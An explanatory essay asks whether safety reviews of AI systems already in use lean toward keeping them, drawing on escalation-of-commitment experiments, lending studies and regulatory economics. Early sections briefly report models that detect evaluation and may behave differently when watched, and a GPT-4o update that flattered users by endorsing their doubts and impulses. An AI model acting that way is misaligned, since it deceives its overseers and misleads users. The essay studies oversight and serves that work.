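# Are safety reviews of AI systems already in use biased toward approval?

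## What a review after deployment decides, and what would count as bias

In a safety review of an AI system, reviewers assess the harm the system might do and decide whether and how people may use it. Many reviews take place before release. A post-deployment review covers a system already in use, and it can end in continued use, modification, restriction or withdrawal. The worry about bias is that a reviewer who would have refused to release a system may hesitate to switch it off once hospitals or customers rely on it. That hesitation could be an error of judgement or a sensible response to the losses that switching the system off would cause.

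### What changes once a system is in use

Deployment begins before a full public launch. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as deployed once it is in "at least partial working operation", which would include a limited trial with real customers. The survey, for the US standards agency NIST, draws on 87 papers and three workshops, and it explains why reviewers learn things after deployment that they could not have learned from earlier tests. Pre-release tests mostly run under controlled conditions. Real users are more varied than testers, the same input can produce different outputs, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use.

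The evidence can change within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in the company's ChatGPT service. Before launch, the new version did well in automated evaluations and a small sample of users liked it, though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, the habit of pleasing users by endorsing their doubts, anger or impulses. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday, staff could see from real use that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was an easy case for withdrawal because an older version was available and the new one had been in general use for only three days.

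Most cases are harder, because dependence on a system grows over time. People form habits around it and firms build products on it, so withdrawal takes away something they already have, whereas a refusal before release would only have kept it from them. Withdrawal is barely possible once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, because copies spread beyond anyone's control. A participant in one of the NIST workshops called such models "impossible to retract".

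Deployment also reverses what happens when a reviewer reaches no decision. If release requires a sign-off, the system stays off the market until the reviewer decides, whereas a system already released stays in use. Missing data, short staffing and slow negotiation therefore favour continued use, even though nobody has judged the system safe. US drug law had the same asymmetry in 2007. According to the National Academies' *Enhancing Postmarket Regulation and Enforcement*, the Food and Drug Administration had strong leverage over a company before approving its drug, because it could refuse. Afterwards, its two main options were to withdraw the approval or try to persuade the manufacturer. Speakers at the meeting on which that account is based disagreed about the cause. Peter Hutt, a lawyer, thought the agency had all the legal power it needed but lacked money.

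### Who reviews, and what they can decide

Four kinds of reviewer do this work, and they differ in what they can see and what they can order. Developers review their own products, as OpenAI did, and they see the most. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes internal teams as having full access to models and training, trusted third-party auditors as having partial access, and outside researchers as able to do little more than send inputs and read outputs.

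Outside evaluators may lack important evidence even when the developer has published its reasoning. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that reviewers of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, had no access to the supporting hazard analyses, if any existed, because Google DeepMind had not published them. The reviewers were assessing a published argument rather than a product in use, but an outsider assessing a deployed system could easily meet the same obstacle. Outside evaluators can also usually only make recommendations.

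Regulators can do more. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and may request access to it, including its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* summary. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may then ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The provider may be able to avoid withdrawal by offering commitments to reduce a systemic risk, which the same article allows the Commission to make binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

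The last kind of reviewer is an organisation that uses a system it did not build, such as a hospital, a police force or a benefits office. US federal agencies are in this position, and they must monitor the systems they use and bring their riskiest uses into compliance by a 2026 deadline. An agency can stop using a system in its own work, but other organisations can keep using it. This division of powers leaves gaps. One participant in the NIST workshops asked of monitoring in general, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

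A review has four possible outcomes. Continued use changes nothing. Modification changes the system, for instance by adding a filter, but not who uses it. Such fixes tend to be partial because, as Vadlamani and colleagues point out, corrections to a deployed model have to come quickly, which leaves no time to retrain it in full. Restriction leaves the system as it is but limits who may use it or for what. Withdrawal ends its use. An approval is any decision that leaves the system in use, with or without a formal permit, so every outcome except withdrawal counts. This matters for judging bias because a reviewer who responds to damning evidence with a token modification has still approved the system. A modification that really removes the danger is also an approval, but in that case approval is the correct decision.

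### Sunk cost and reversal cost

Sunk costs and reversal costs both influence a reviewer who is considering withdrawing a system, but only reversal costs should. A sunk cost is money or effort already spent that can't be recovered. A reversal cost is the future cost of withdrawing the system, which may fall on its developer, its users or others.

Suppose a family paid £3,000 for a boiler last year, and in January an engineer warns that it has a small chance of leaking carbon monoxide. The £3,000 is a sunk cost. The money is gone whether or not they keep the boiler, so it is no reason to keep it. The reversal cost is what they would face from now on if they removed the boiler: the engineer's fee, the price of a replacement and a week without heating in midwinter. The family should weigh all of that against the risk of a leak. They may well decide to buy a detector and run the boiler until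 the new one arrives.

The money spent on training an AI system is a sunk cost. The work of moving customers to something else is a reversal cost, and so is the harm to patients if a hospital's triage tool is suddenly shut off. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a paper on how language models handle failing investments, states the usual rule that a rational decision-maker ignores past spending and considers only what comes next. But a system that was expensive to build often has many users, so a reviewer who is moved by the sunk cost can honestly cite a large reversal cost as the reason for keeping it in use.

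*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) builds this distinction into an economic model. In the model, a regulator learns the true effects of an activity only after allowing it, and then stops it only if the future harm exceeds the cost of undoing it. The regulator may therefore be right to leave an activity alone now even though it should have blocked it at the start, had it known the effects. The paper adds that a firm can raise the cost of reversal on purpose, and cites Facebook, which bought WhatsApp with regulators' approval in 2014 and later began integrating the two services, making a break-up more expensive. A reviewer who takes the reversal cost as given may be rewarding a firm for inflating it.

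### Under-rejection and the approval rate

Under-rejection means leaving a system in use when the evidence supports withdrawing it, even after accounting for the harm withdrawal would do. A reviewer has not under-rejected if they keep a system on good evidence and it later fails through bad luck, or if they keep a flawed system because removing it suddenly would do more harm. Any reviewer will make some errors in each direction, so a single mistake does not establish bias. A reviewer is biased toward approval if their errors lean toward leaving systems in use.

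A high approval rate is poor evidence of this. Suppose that 100 systems are in use and that reviewers should withdraw 5 of them. A perfect reviewer approves 95. A reviewer who catches nothing approves 100. The best and the worst performance on dangerous systems lie only five percentage points apart, and other reviewers can match the perfect rate while doing badly:

| Reviewer | Bad systems withdrawn (of 5) | Sound systems withdrawn (of 95) | Approval rate | Bad systems left in use |
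|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 5 | 0 | 95% | 0% |
| Catches nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Withdraws five, all the wrong ones | 0 | 5 | 95% | 100% |
| Catches three, with two false alarms | 3 | 2 | 95% | 40% |

The last column measures under-rejection, and filling it in requires knowing which five systems were bad. In a real review, nobody knows which systems are bad, or how many. If only two were bad, an approval rate of 95 percent would mean that the reviewer had wrongly rejected at least three systems.

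Comparing approval rates before and after release is not much help in detecting bias either, because the earlier review has already removed some of the bad systems. Suppose developers propose 120 systems, 25 of them bad, and pre-release reviewers stop 20 of the bad ones and approve the other 100 systems, or 83 percent. A perfect reviewer of those 100 then approves 95 percent. The approval rate rises by 12 points even though the later reviewer made no mistakes and the earlier ones let five bad systems through.

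### Three better tests

An experimenter can randomly assign reviewers to two groups and give both the same evidence, telling one group that the system awaits release and the other that it is already in use. If the second group approves more often, something about deployment has influenced the reviewers' decisions, since random assignment rules out prior differences between the groups.

Strand, Sandman and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment in *Withdrawing versus Withholding Treatments in Medical Reimbursement Decisions*. Participants read about a medicine that an independent assessment had found not to be worth its cost. In one version, a public health agency would withhold it from patients seeking it; in another, the agency would withdraw it from patients already taking it. About 29 percent accepted withholding and 18 percent accepted withdrawal. The result is somewhat fragile. The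 researchers found no significant difference on a seven-point scale of acceptability, and a follow-up article, *Nuanced Public Support for Rationing Treatments by Withdrawing and Withholding*, notes that an earlier study by the same group had found a difference in the opposite direction. The experiment also differs from AI review because its participants were members of the public judging value for money, not professionals judging danger.

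A more serious problem with reading the 11-point gap as bias is that a patient who loses a medicine that is working may suffer more than one who never had it. Part of the gap, perhaps all of it, could be a fair allowance for that extra harm. An experiment on reviewers of AI systems would have to tell both groups how much harm withdrawing the system would cause, and set that harm too low to change the right answer. Any remaining gap would be hard to defend, but it would only show how people judge a written case when their own reputations aren't at stake.

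If people cling to their own past decisions, someone who did not make the original decision should be quicker to reverse it. Bad bank loans are a natural comparison, since they are also approvals that later evidence has undermined. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks over nine years and found that turnover among senior executives predicted both the money that banks set aside for loan losses and the bad loans they wrote off, but that provisions and write-offs did not influence turnover.

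However, a newcomer's harsher verdict is not necessarily the better one. Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019), in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, studied 79 changes of chief executive at Indian government-owned banks, where chiefs retire at a fixed age regardless of the bank's performance. New chiefs raised provisions for bad loans, relative to income, by 8.5 percent in their first quarter. Earlier research suggests that share prices should have risen if the new chiefs were exposing losses their predecessors had hidden, but prices fell by 1.7 percent around the announcement of results. Lending also shrank, and not because the new chiefs cut off loans that their predecessors had kept alive. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the new chiefs were mostly protecting themselves against risks they could not yet see.

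A later study of Indian banks suggests the opposite. Tantri (2025), in *Lending in a Crisis*, reports that banks that changed chief executives during a financial crisis were less likely to keep lending to weak firms, and attributes the difference to incumbents covering up to protect their careers. The underlying paper, *Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending* (2025), argues that a new chief executive gains nothing from delay, because the eventual default will probably still come during their own tenure.

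This comparison can show that a verdict depends on who gives it, but telling which reviewer is right also requires checking how the loans, or the AI systems, turned out. A fresh AI reviewer might withdraw a system simply because it is unfamiliar.

**Later harm.** Researchers can also compare how much harm systems cause after approval. If those approved after deployment cause more harm than those approved before release, the later reviewers seem to have applied a lower standard. Harm would need to be measured per use, since a widely used system has more chances to hurt someone.

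Studies of discrimination in lending and policing have used this kind of comparison for decades, but it has a known flaw, which is that outcomes can differ between groups held to the same standard. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, illustrate this with a lender who accepts anyone at least 50 percent likely to repay. Borrowers from one group repay 71 percent of the time and those from another 64 percent, because the first group has more very safe applicants. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, analyzed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that this flaw can produce misleading results in practice.

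Gaebler and Goel partly solve this problem by looking at decision rates and outcomes together. They prove that if one group is approved more often and also turns out worse, it was held to a lower standard. The proof assumes, roughly, that risk is equally hard to judge in both groups. That is doubtful for AI reviews, since a reviewer with months of real-world evidence can judge risk better than one with only test results. But better evidence should make the later approvals safer, and so should an earlier review that has already removed some bad systems. If the later approvals still turned out more harmful, and reviewers were also approving more often, a lower standard would be the natural explanation.

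A lower bar for systems already in use does not prove bias, because the disruption of withdrawing them justifies lowering the bar to some extent. The comparison also misses nearly all mistaken withdrawals, since a withdrawn system causes no later harm and nobody records the good it would have done.

Reversal cost thus complicates all three tests, and much of the disagreement about reviews of deployed AI is over how much leniency it can excuse. One view is that reviewers are too lenient because they defend what they or their institutions have already approved. Another is that their leniency is mostly justified, because withdrawal is costly and a system with a record of real use is better understood than a new one. The third is that reviewers' serious error is being too strict, because after a public alarm they reject systems they should have kept.

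## The view that reviewers defend what they have already approved

When reviewers receive bad news about a system they approved, they have to judge both the system and, in effect, their own earlier decision. Withdrawing the system comes close to admitting that the approval was a mistake. On this view, reviewers tend to avoid that admission by judging the system leniently, often without noticing.

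Psychologists call the wider pattern escalation of commitment, which means persisting with a course of action after bad news, especially one you chose yourself. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions for it: a choice into which somebody has put money, time or effort, a later sign that it is going badly, and a chance to carry on or withdraw. A post-deployment review fits this description if the reviewer also approved the release. Developers reviewing their own products are in that position, as is a hospital reviewing a tool it chose to buy. An outside evaluator who first sees the system after release has no past decision to protect, so the view in its simplest form does not apply to them.

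### Staw's experiment

Most of the evidence builds on an experiment that the psychologist Barry Staw published in 1976. He asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to play a financial officer at a company whose earnings were falling. The company had an extra 10 million dollars to put into one of its two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products.

Some students studied the figures, chose a division and wrote a short justification. Others read that a different financial officer had already chosen. Staw then showed everyone the results for the next five years. In one version, the funded division had returned to profit while the unfunded one kept declining. In the other, the funded division had declined further and the unfunded one had recovered. Each student then divided 20 million dollars between the two divisions in any proportion. Staw measured commitment by how much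 they gave the division that had received the first 10 million.

Staw compared students who had picked a division and watched it fail with students who had inherited the same failing division from someone else. Students who had made the first choice gave more money to that division, and they gave the most when it had done badly. Both groups had the same figures, so who made the first choice should not have affected the amount.

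The effect of responsibility was d = 0.49, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.49 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, the average person in the higher group scores above roughly 69 percent of the lower group, so the groups still overlap a lot.

Nobody can say how much money the failing division should have received. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, explain that researchers therefore treat people who did not make the first decision as more or less impartial, and measure how far the choices of those who did make it differ from theirs.

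A weakness of this method is that students who chose Consumer Products had looked at the figures and thought it the better investment, while many of those who inherited that choice would have picked the other division. Some of the gap may therefore come from an honest difference of opinion that predated the bad news. Schultze and colleagues accept that such preferences can raise reinvestment directly. A reviewer who approved an AI system presumably also thought well of it, perhaps for reasons that still hold.

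### Why people might persist

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, notes that researchers had by then offered a variety of theories and tested numerous possible causes. Staw's own explanation was self-justification. People want to think of themselves as competent, and a failed decision threatens that. Putting in more money lets them keep hoping that the decision will turn out to have been right.

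A rival explanation relies on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, in which each further loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the pain of a loss grows with its square root. A certain loss of 100 then causes 10 units of pain. A coin toss between losing nothing and losing 200 causes either 0 or about 14 units, or about 7 on average. The gamble feels better, although the expected loss is also 100. A reviewer who sees withdrawing a system as a certain loss of face and effort may likewise keep it and hope the problem goes away, at the risk of a much worse accident.

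Staw's result is consistent with both explanations. People who made the first decision are more likely to see its failure as their own loss, so loss framing would also make them persist more than newcomers. The remedy depends on the cause. If it is self-justification, someone else should take over the decision, but if it is loss framing, describing the options differently might be enough. According to *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, few experiments have tested whether describing options as gains or losses changes escalation.

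A third possibility is that people want to finish what they have started. In many experiments, the project that has had more money spent on it is also closer to completion, so what looks like attachment to past spending may be a wish to finish. This should matter less for AI systems already in use, since the work of building and releasing them is finished, but it might still affect a developer halfway through a promised repair.

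People may also persist because they dread finding out that they gave up too soon. Wong and Kwong reported evidence for this in 2007, and Dhanda and colleagues tried to reproduce it with 568 Americans. Participants imagined a ten-dollar bet between friends over whether a bus would arrive soon. Some had started the bet and others had taken it over. Some would learn whether the bus came even if they withdrew, and others would not. Neither difference had the predicted effect on their willingness to continue. If this dread did drive persistence, it would favour withdrawing AI systems, because reviewers seldom learn whether a withdrawn system would have hurt anybody, but the failed replication gives little reason to expect that effect.

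### The pull of money already spent

Staw held the spending constant and varied who was responsible for it, while other researchers varied the spending. Wang and Keil (2007) pooled 20 experiments in *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* to measure the overall size of the sunk cost effect, which they said nobody had yet done. A later meta-analysis pooled about 100 results from research between 1976 and 2013. It found that people were more inclined to stick with an option when more money had gone into it, with an average effect of 0.50.

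The larger meta-analysis separates decisions about whether to use something already paid for from decisions about whether to keep funding something unfinished. An example of the first is someone who buys a theatre ticket and goes to the play because of what the ticket cost, despite a later invitation to a dinner they would enjoy more. An example of the second is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which kept receiving money after its commercial prospects had become doubtful. The effect was 0.58 for decisions about use and 0.44 for decisions about continued funding, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

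Most reviews of deployed AI are more like the theatre ticket case, because the system already exists and its users can benefit from it immediately without further development. A hospital that has paid for a three-year licence is in almost the same position as the ticket holder. A developer that must spend another six months making its product safe is closer to the Concorde case, since the benefit depends on further investment. A single review can therefore involve both kinds of decision.

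The distinction matters because time had opposite effects on the two. As time passed after a payment, past spending had less influence on people deciding whether to use something, but it had more influence after long delays on people deciding whether to finish something. If this carried over to AI, which is speculative, the price a hospital paid for its licence would influence it less over the years, while a developer would grow more attached to a product it kept repairing. In the experiments on unfinished projects, more time usually also meant more spending, and the meta-analysis could not separate their effects. In a real deployment, dependence on the system also grows over time, so a reviewer's increasing reluctance to withdraw it might be entirely reasonable.

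There are other reasons to be cautious about the average. Results varied far more between experiments than sampling error would explain, and most of the experiments used imaginary scenarios. One exception was a large field experiment in Zambia, where researchers sold households a water purification solution at different prices. Families who had paid more did not use it more. The meta-analysis suggests that people may have thought less about the price than they would in a written scenario, and that they could store the solution for later. Both points are reasonable, but a reviewer reading incident reports may not be thinking about the development budget either.

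Training in economics did not reliably protect people. The estimated benefit was close to zero for decisions about use, and too uncertain to distinguish from zero for unfinished projects. But few of the people tested resembled professional reviewers. In the studies of unfinished projects, only three samples consisted of non-students who knew economic decision-making well.

Past spending might also influence reviewers who had no part in it. In one set of experiments, people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake when somebody else had put time, effort and money into it. A nuclear industry executive expected a similar reaction from government. He said the industry should start building plants before its opponents noticed, because by the time they challenged the licence there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". His reasoning was partly sound economics, since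 finishing a half-built plant costs less than building a new one. But he also expected officials to be reluctant to abandon a huge investment simply because it was huge. If he was right about that, regulators could be too lenient toward an expensive system even if they had never approved it.

### Repeating Staw's experiment

For more than forty years, researchers built on Staw's result without publishing a close replication. One warning sign was Singer and Singer (1986), which made people responsible for a choice that had gone badly. Staw had seen the strongest escalation in this condition, but Singer and Singer observed none. Depending on their personality, participants either cut the failing division's funds or split the money about evenly. But the experiment used only this one condition of Staw's design. Without a group that had inherited the choice, it could not show whether participants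 who split the money evenly gave the failing division more than an impartial person would have.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of Commitment Is Independent of Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection*, ran the full comparison with 365 Polish speakers, using a translation of Staw's text. Participants gave more money to divisions that were doing well. It made practically no difference whether they had made the first choice themselves (p = 0.83), and there was no sign that responsibility for that choice led people to give more after bad news (p = 0.70). The sample was large enough to give a good chance of detecting an effect about half the size of Staw's. Boredom does not seem to explain the result either, since only 40 people divided the money equally, which was the easiest response.

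Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly, but Białek and colleagues dropped this step because writing a justification also helps people remember the information. Their reason makes sense for a study of responsibility alone, but dropping the step makes the experiment less like a safety review, in which the person approving a system normally has to write down why. If people become defensive because they have put their reasons on record, this version of the experiment removed part of the cause.

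Dhanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400 participants recruited online and got a different result. They registered their plan in advance and followed the original materials closely. The table shows the average amount, out of 20 million dollars, that each group put into the division chosen first.

| Who made the first choice | Division had done well | Division had done badly |
|---|---|---|
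| The participant | $11.49 million | $8.41 million |
| Another financial officer | $9.02 million | $6.99 million |

Responsibility again raised the allocation, with an effect of 0.41, not far below Staw's, but the rest of the pattern did not replicate. Staw's students had given more to a division after bad results than after good ones, whereas these participants gave less. Responsibility also did not raise the allocation more after bad results. People who had made the first choice gave 1.4 million dollars more than the others after bad results and 2.5 million more after good ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

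A safety review corresponds to the right-hand column, because bad news raises the question of withdrawal. The gap there is roughly 0.3 standard deviations, and Dhanda and colleagues do not include it among the pairs of groups they report as different. Even people who had chosen the failing division responded to the bad news and gave the division only 42 percent of the money, slightly more than people with no stake in the original choice did.

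FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an online record of attempts to repeat Staw's study, lists the Polish failure and one mixed result from 2022. Dhanda and colleagues suggest that translation may explain the Polish result, but that is a guess. Both large replications count against the strong version of the view, in which failure makes the people responsible for a decision commit to it even more deeply. Only one of them supports a milder version, in which people lean somewhat toward whatever they chose. A lean of that size could easily decide a close case, though it would rarely keep a plainly dangerous system in use.

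### How responsible people read the evidence

A biased reviewer might look only for reassuring evidence, or might look at everything and give the reassuring parts too much weight. For years, researchers studying escalation favoured the first explanation, mainly because of a single study by Conlon and Parks in 1987. In that study, people responsible for a failing investment preferred information about the project's past, while everyone else preferred information about its prospects. Conlon and Parks concluded that the responsible people were looking to justify what they had done.

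Schultze and colleagues doubted this and ran four experiments at the University of Göttingen. They repeated the 1987 study with a much larger sample, then tested the idea again with better materials. People responsible for a failure searched for information in the same way as people who were not, and showed no preference for evidence that supported investing more. The third and fourth experiments also tested how participants judged the information. Responsible people's judgments favoured reinvestment more than other people's did, and this accounted for part of their greater willingness to put in more money.

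Schultze and colleagues' explanation is that people facing losses want to be fair, or at least to look fair, and can easily search fairly by reading as many critical documents as favourable ones. Evaluating the documents fairly is harder because an unwelcome document attracts more attention, and a reader who pays more attention finds more faults. The reader may not realise that they are treating the documents differently.

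Suppose a hospital approved a triage tool last year and now has 40 incident reports about it and a reassuring accuracy study from the vendor. The reviewer reads and cites both, but dismisses the incidents as poorly documented, which they are, and accepts the study without asking how the vendor selected its patients. An auditor who checked only whether the reviewer had consulted enough sources would find nothing wrong. To detect the problem, the hospital could ask someone who did not know about the earlier approval to judge how credible each document was.

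Some of this unequal treatment may be justified. A driver whose fuel gauge reads empty an hour after he filled the tank is right to suspect the gauge. Similarly, a reviewer with good reasons to trust a system should want stronger evidence before believing that it is dangerous. The mistake is to count the same trust twice, first when discounting the incident reports and again when weighing the discounted reports against the system's good record. Reviewers are less likely to do this if they judge the documents before considering the overall case. Deciding beforehand which findings would require withdrawal may also help.

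Schultze and colleagues also note that people escalate less when further information makes the failure unmistakable. Most experiments on escalation use disappointing but ambiguous results, because otherwise everyone would withdraw. Leniency toward deployed AI should therefore be greatest where the evidence is mixed, such as when harms are rare or could have another cause. OpenAI's quick reversal of its GPT-4o update fits this prediction, though it was an easy case.

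### When stopping is the action

A deployed system keeps running until somebody stops it, which would seem to make withdrawal harder because people often prefer to leave things as they are. However, Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, found evidence that people tend to prefer action after bad news.

An earlier study asked people which of two football coaches would feel more regret after both their teams lost 3–0. One coach had changed his line-up and the other had not. When people were told nothing about previous matches, 78 percent thought the coach who had made changes would feel more regret. When they were told that both teams had also lost their previous match, only 31 percent thought so. People seem to expect someone to act after a failure.

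Feldman and Wong applied this to a project developing a device to hide aircraft from radar. Participants imagined that they had started the project, that half of its 10-million-dollar budget was gone and that a competitor had just launched a better product. In one version, the project would end unless they acted to authorise more money. In the other, the budget was already in place and the project would continue unless they acted to stop it. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to proceed.

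In the first experiment, with 82 students in Hong Kong, the average was 57 when continuing required action and 40 when stopping required action. The gap was in the same direction but smaller in three further experiments, two of them with Americans recruited online, and in one of the three it was small enough to be due to chance. Across all four experiments the effect was 0.37, about as large as the effect of responsibility in the replication by Dhanda and colleagues.

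This result suggests that reviewers who have just received bad news may be more willing to withdraw a deployed AI system than the original escalation experiments imply, because withdrawing it is an action and leaving it in use is not. Staw's participants had to hand out new money, which may have felt to them like doing something about the problem. He could therefore have found more escalation than a review of a running system would produce.

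Delay still gives a deployed system an advantage despite this finding. Feldman and Wong required every participant to answer, but a real review can last for months while people keep using the system. They also offered only two options, whereas a real reviewer can add a filter or publish a warning, either of which might satisfy the urge to act without removing the danger. Feldman and Wong did not test whether reviewers would do this. All four experiments used the same story and labelled the options as taking action or taking no action, and Feldman and Wong call for tests in other scenarios and in real life before anyone draws strong conclusions.

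### From money to safety

In nearly all of this research, people decide what to do with a company's money, whereas a safety reviewer decides whether strangers will be exposed to harm. It is not obvious whether this difference makes reviewers more or less likely to defend an earlier approval. Many people would be more careful with a patient's life than with an imaginary budget. Reviewers also have a personal reason for caution that participants in the experiments lack. If someone later gets hurt, having approved the system again after a warning will look much worse than having approved it once.

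On the other hand, safety evidence leaves more room for biased reading than the evidence in Staw's experiment, where participants had a table of five years of profits and losses. A reviewer of a medical chatbot may have a few alarming conversations but not know exactly how many people use it or what they would have done without it. If people responsible for an earlier decision go wrong mainly in how they weigh ambiguous evidence, the problem could be worse in safety reviews than in the laboratory.

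Evidence from medicine gives the comparison some support. Białek and colleagues cite a 2019 article about doctors who keep giving a patient an unsuccessful treatment that they would be unwilling to start in another patient with identical symptoms. These doctors are professionals making decisions about health, and continuing a treatment rather than starting one closely resembles reviewing a system after release rather than before. But, as with the public's reluctance to withdraw medicines, part of the doctors' reluctance to stop could be a fair allowance for the harm of stopping.

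The closest parallel to a reviewer defending an approval is a supervisor rating an employee they helped to hire, which F. David Schoorman studied in 1988. As Schultze and colleagues summarise the result, people who were responsible for selecting someone rated that person's poor performance more favourably than people who were not. An earlier experiment by Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman had found the same. This resembles AI review in several ways. Hiring is an approval made on limited evidence, the employee then does real work, and the supervisor must assess that work knowing that a bad rating reflects on the original choice. Unlike Staw's students, the supervisor is only making a judgement and has no more money to invest.

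Neither study tested whether the biased ratings affected later decisions, so they do not show that supervisors kept employees they should have dismissed. A supervisor can give a generous appraisal and still dismiss someone after a serious mistake, just as a reviewer can describe a system too kindly and still withdraw it. The kinder ratings may also have been more accurate, since the supervisors who did the hiring might have known things about the employee that a colleague did not. The stakes differ too, because an employee's poor performance usually loses the employer money or time, while the failure of a triage tool can kill a patient.

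A closer test would give the same incident file to people who had approved an AI system and to colleagues who had not, and record who chose to withdraw the system.

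## The view that keeping a deployed system is usually the right decision

In the escalation experiments, people who did not make the first decision serve as the impartial standard. But even an impartial newcomer may have good reason to keep an AI system in use that they would have refused to release. Withdrawing it would deprive people who rely on it, and months of use may have revealed more about it than any test could. On this view, most of the leniency in post-deployment reviews is a fair response to users' reliance on the system and to evidence that did not exist before release.

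### When withdrawal is worth its cost

Ottaviani and Wickelgren state this view precisely in a model where a regulator watches an activity for one period before deciding whether to stop it. They write mainly about company mergers but apply the same reasoning to drugs, genetically modified crops and other things whose effects become clear only in use.

The decision to stop depends on θ (theta), n and k. θ is the welfare the activity produces in each period, counting everyone's gains and losses, including the firm's profit. n is the weight of everything after the first period relative to the first period, so if n is 5, the future matters five times as much. k is the one-time reversal cost if the regulator stops the activity.

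If the regulator lets the activity continue, society gets nθ from then on. If the regulator stops it, society loses k and the activity does no further good or harm. Stopping is therefore better only when nθ is less than −k, or equivalently when θ is less than −k/n.

When θ lies between −k/n and 0, the activity does more harm than good, and a regulator who had known this at the start would have refused it. But the remaining harm is smaller than the cost of preventing it, so the activity should now continue.

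Under the same rule, a reviewer who keeps a system with θ below −k/n is too lenient, however large k is. Harm recurs every period but the reversal cost is incurred only once, so a given k justifies less harm per period the longer the system would stay in use. A reversal cost of 10 justifies tolerating up to 10 units of harm per period if n is 1, but only 1 unit if n is 10.

### A worked example

Suppose a regulator is considering an AI system that helps hospitals decide which patients to see first. The future counts for five times as much as the trial period, so n is 5. The regulator gives the system a 40 percent chance of doing 2 units of good per period, a 40 percent chance of doing 1 unit of harm, and a 20 percent chance of doing 4 units of harm. Withdrawing it after the trial would do 10 units of harm, so the cutoff is −10/5, or −2.

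| θ | Probability | Welfare in the trial | Best decision afterwards | Welfare after that decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.4 | +2 | Keep | +10 | +12 |
| −1 | 0.4 | −1 | Keep | −5 | −6 |
| −4 | 0.2 | −4 | Withdraw | −10 | −14 |

If θ turns out to be −1, the system will do 5 more units of harm if it is kept, while removing it would mean a loss of 10. A strict regulator who removed it anyway would end up with −11 instead of −6. If θ turns out to be −4, the remaining harm is 20 units, so removing the system is the smaller loss.

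Weighting each total by its probability gives 0.4 × 12 − 0.4 × 6 − 0.2 × 14 = −0.4. The regulator should therefore refuse to release the system, even though keeping it would be the right decision four times out of five once it was in use.

In general, the expected welfare from release is E[θ] + E[max(nθ, −k)], where E means the average over the possible values of θ. The first term is the expected welfare during the trial period, and the second is the expected welfare afterwards, when the regulator can choose the better option. In this example, the total is 1.6 − 0.2k for any k between 5 and 20, so release is worth allowing only if k is below 8.

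When reversal costs nothing, release is worth 3.6 units even though the average system does harm (E[θ] is −0.4), because the regulator can keep the good systems and drop the others. Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove that a longer future and greater uncertainty both raise the highest k at which release makes sense. For example, increasing n from 5 to 10 would raise the limit from 8 to 18, because the regulator could use what it learned in the trial for longer.

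Anyone who defends lenient reviews by pointing to the cost of withdrawal should also accept that cost as a reason to be strict before release. A government that releases systems freely because it can always withdraw them, and then keeps them because withdrawal is too expensive, has made a mistake at one stage or the other.

### What reviewers learn from use

Ottaviani and Wickelgren assume that one period of use reveals θ exactly, but real evidence arrives gradually and is often ambiguous. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) model this gradual learning in *Regulation with Experimentation*. In their model, a product is either good or bad, and a reviewer updates the probability that it is good, first from tests and later from use. Tests cost money but do not expose the public to the product. Use adds no research cost, but it helps people if the product is good and harms them if it is bad.

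The best policy has a cutoff for each decision. During testing, the reviewer releases the product if the probability rises high enough and abandons it if the probability falls low enough. After release, the reviewer withdraws it only if the probability falls to a cutoff between those two levels. Suppose the cutoffs are 90 percent for release and 50 percent for withdrawal. At 70 percent, a reviewer would be right to keep testing a new product and right to leave a released one on the market, even if the evidence for both were identical.

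In this model, the gap between the cutoffs comes from the value of learning more, not from k, because withdrawal costs nothing. Before release, the reviewer can learn from further tests while the public is protected, but withdrawal after release is permanent, so it ends any chance of discovering that the product was good.

Keeping a system can be right even when it is expected to do slight harm in the short run. Suppose a system is equally likely to do 2 units of good or 3 units of harm a month, and one more month of use will show which. The expected harm from that month is half a unit. But if the system is good and would run for ten months after that, it would do another 20 units of good. Because there is an even chance that it is good, the expected benefit from those ten months is 10 units.

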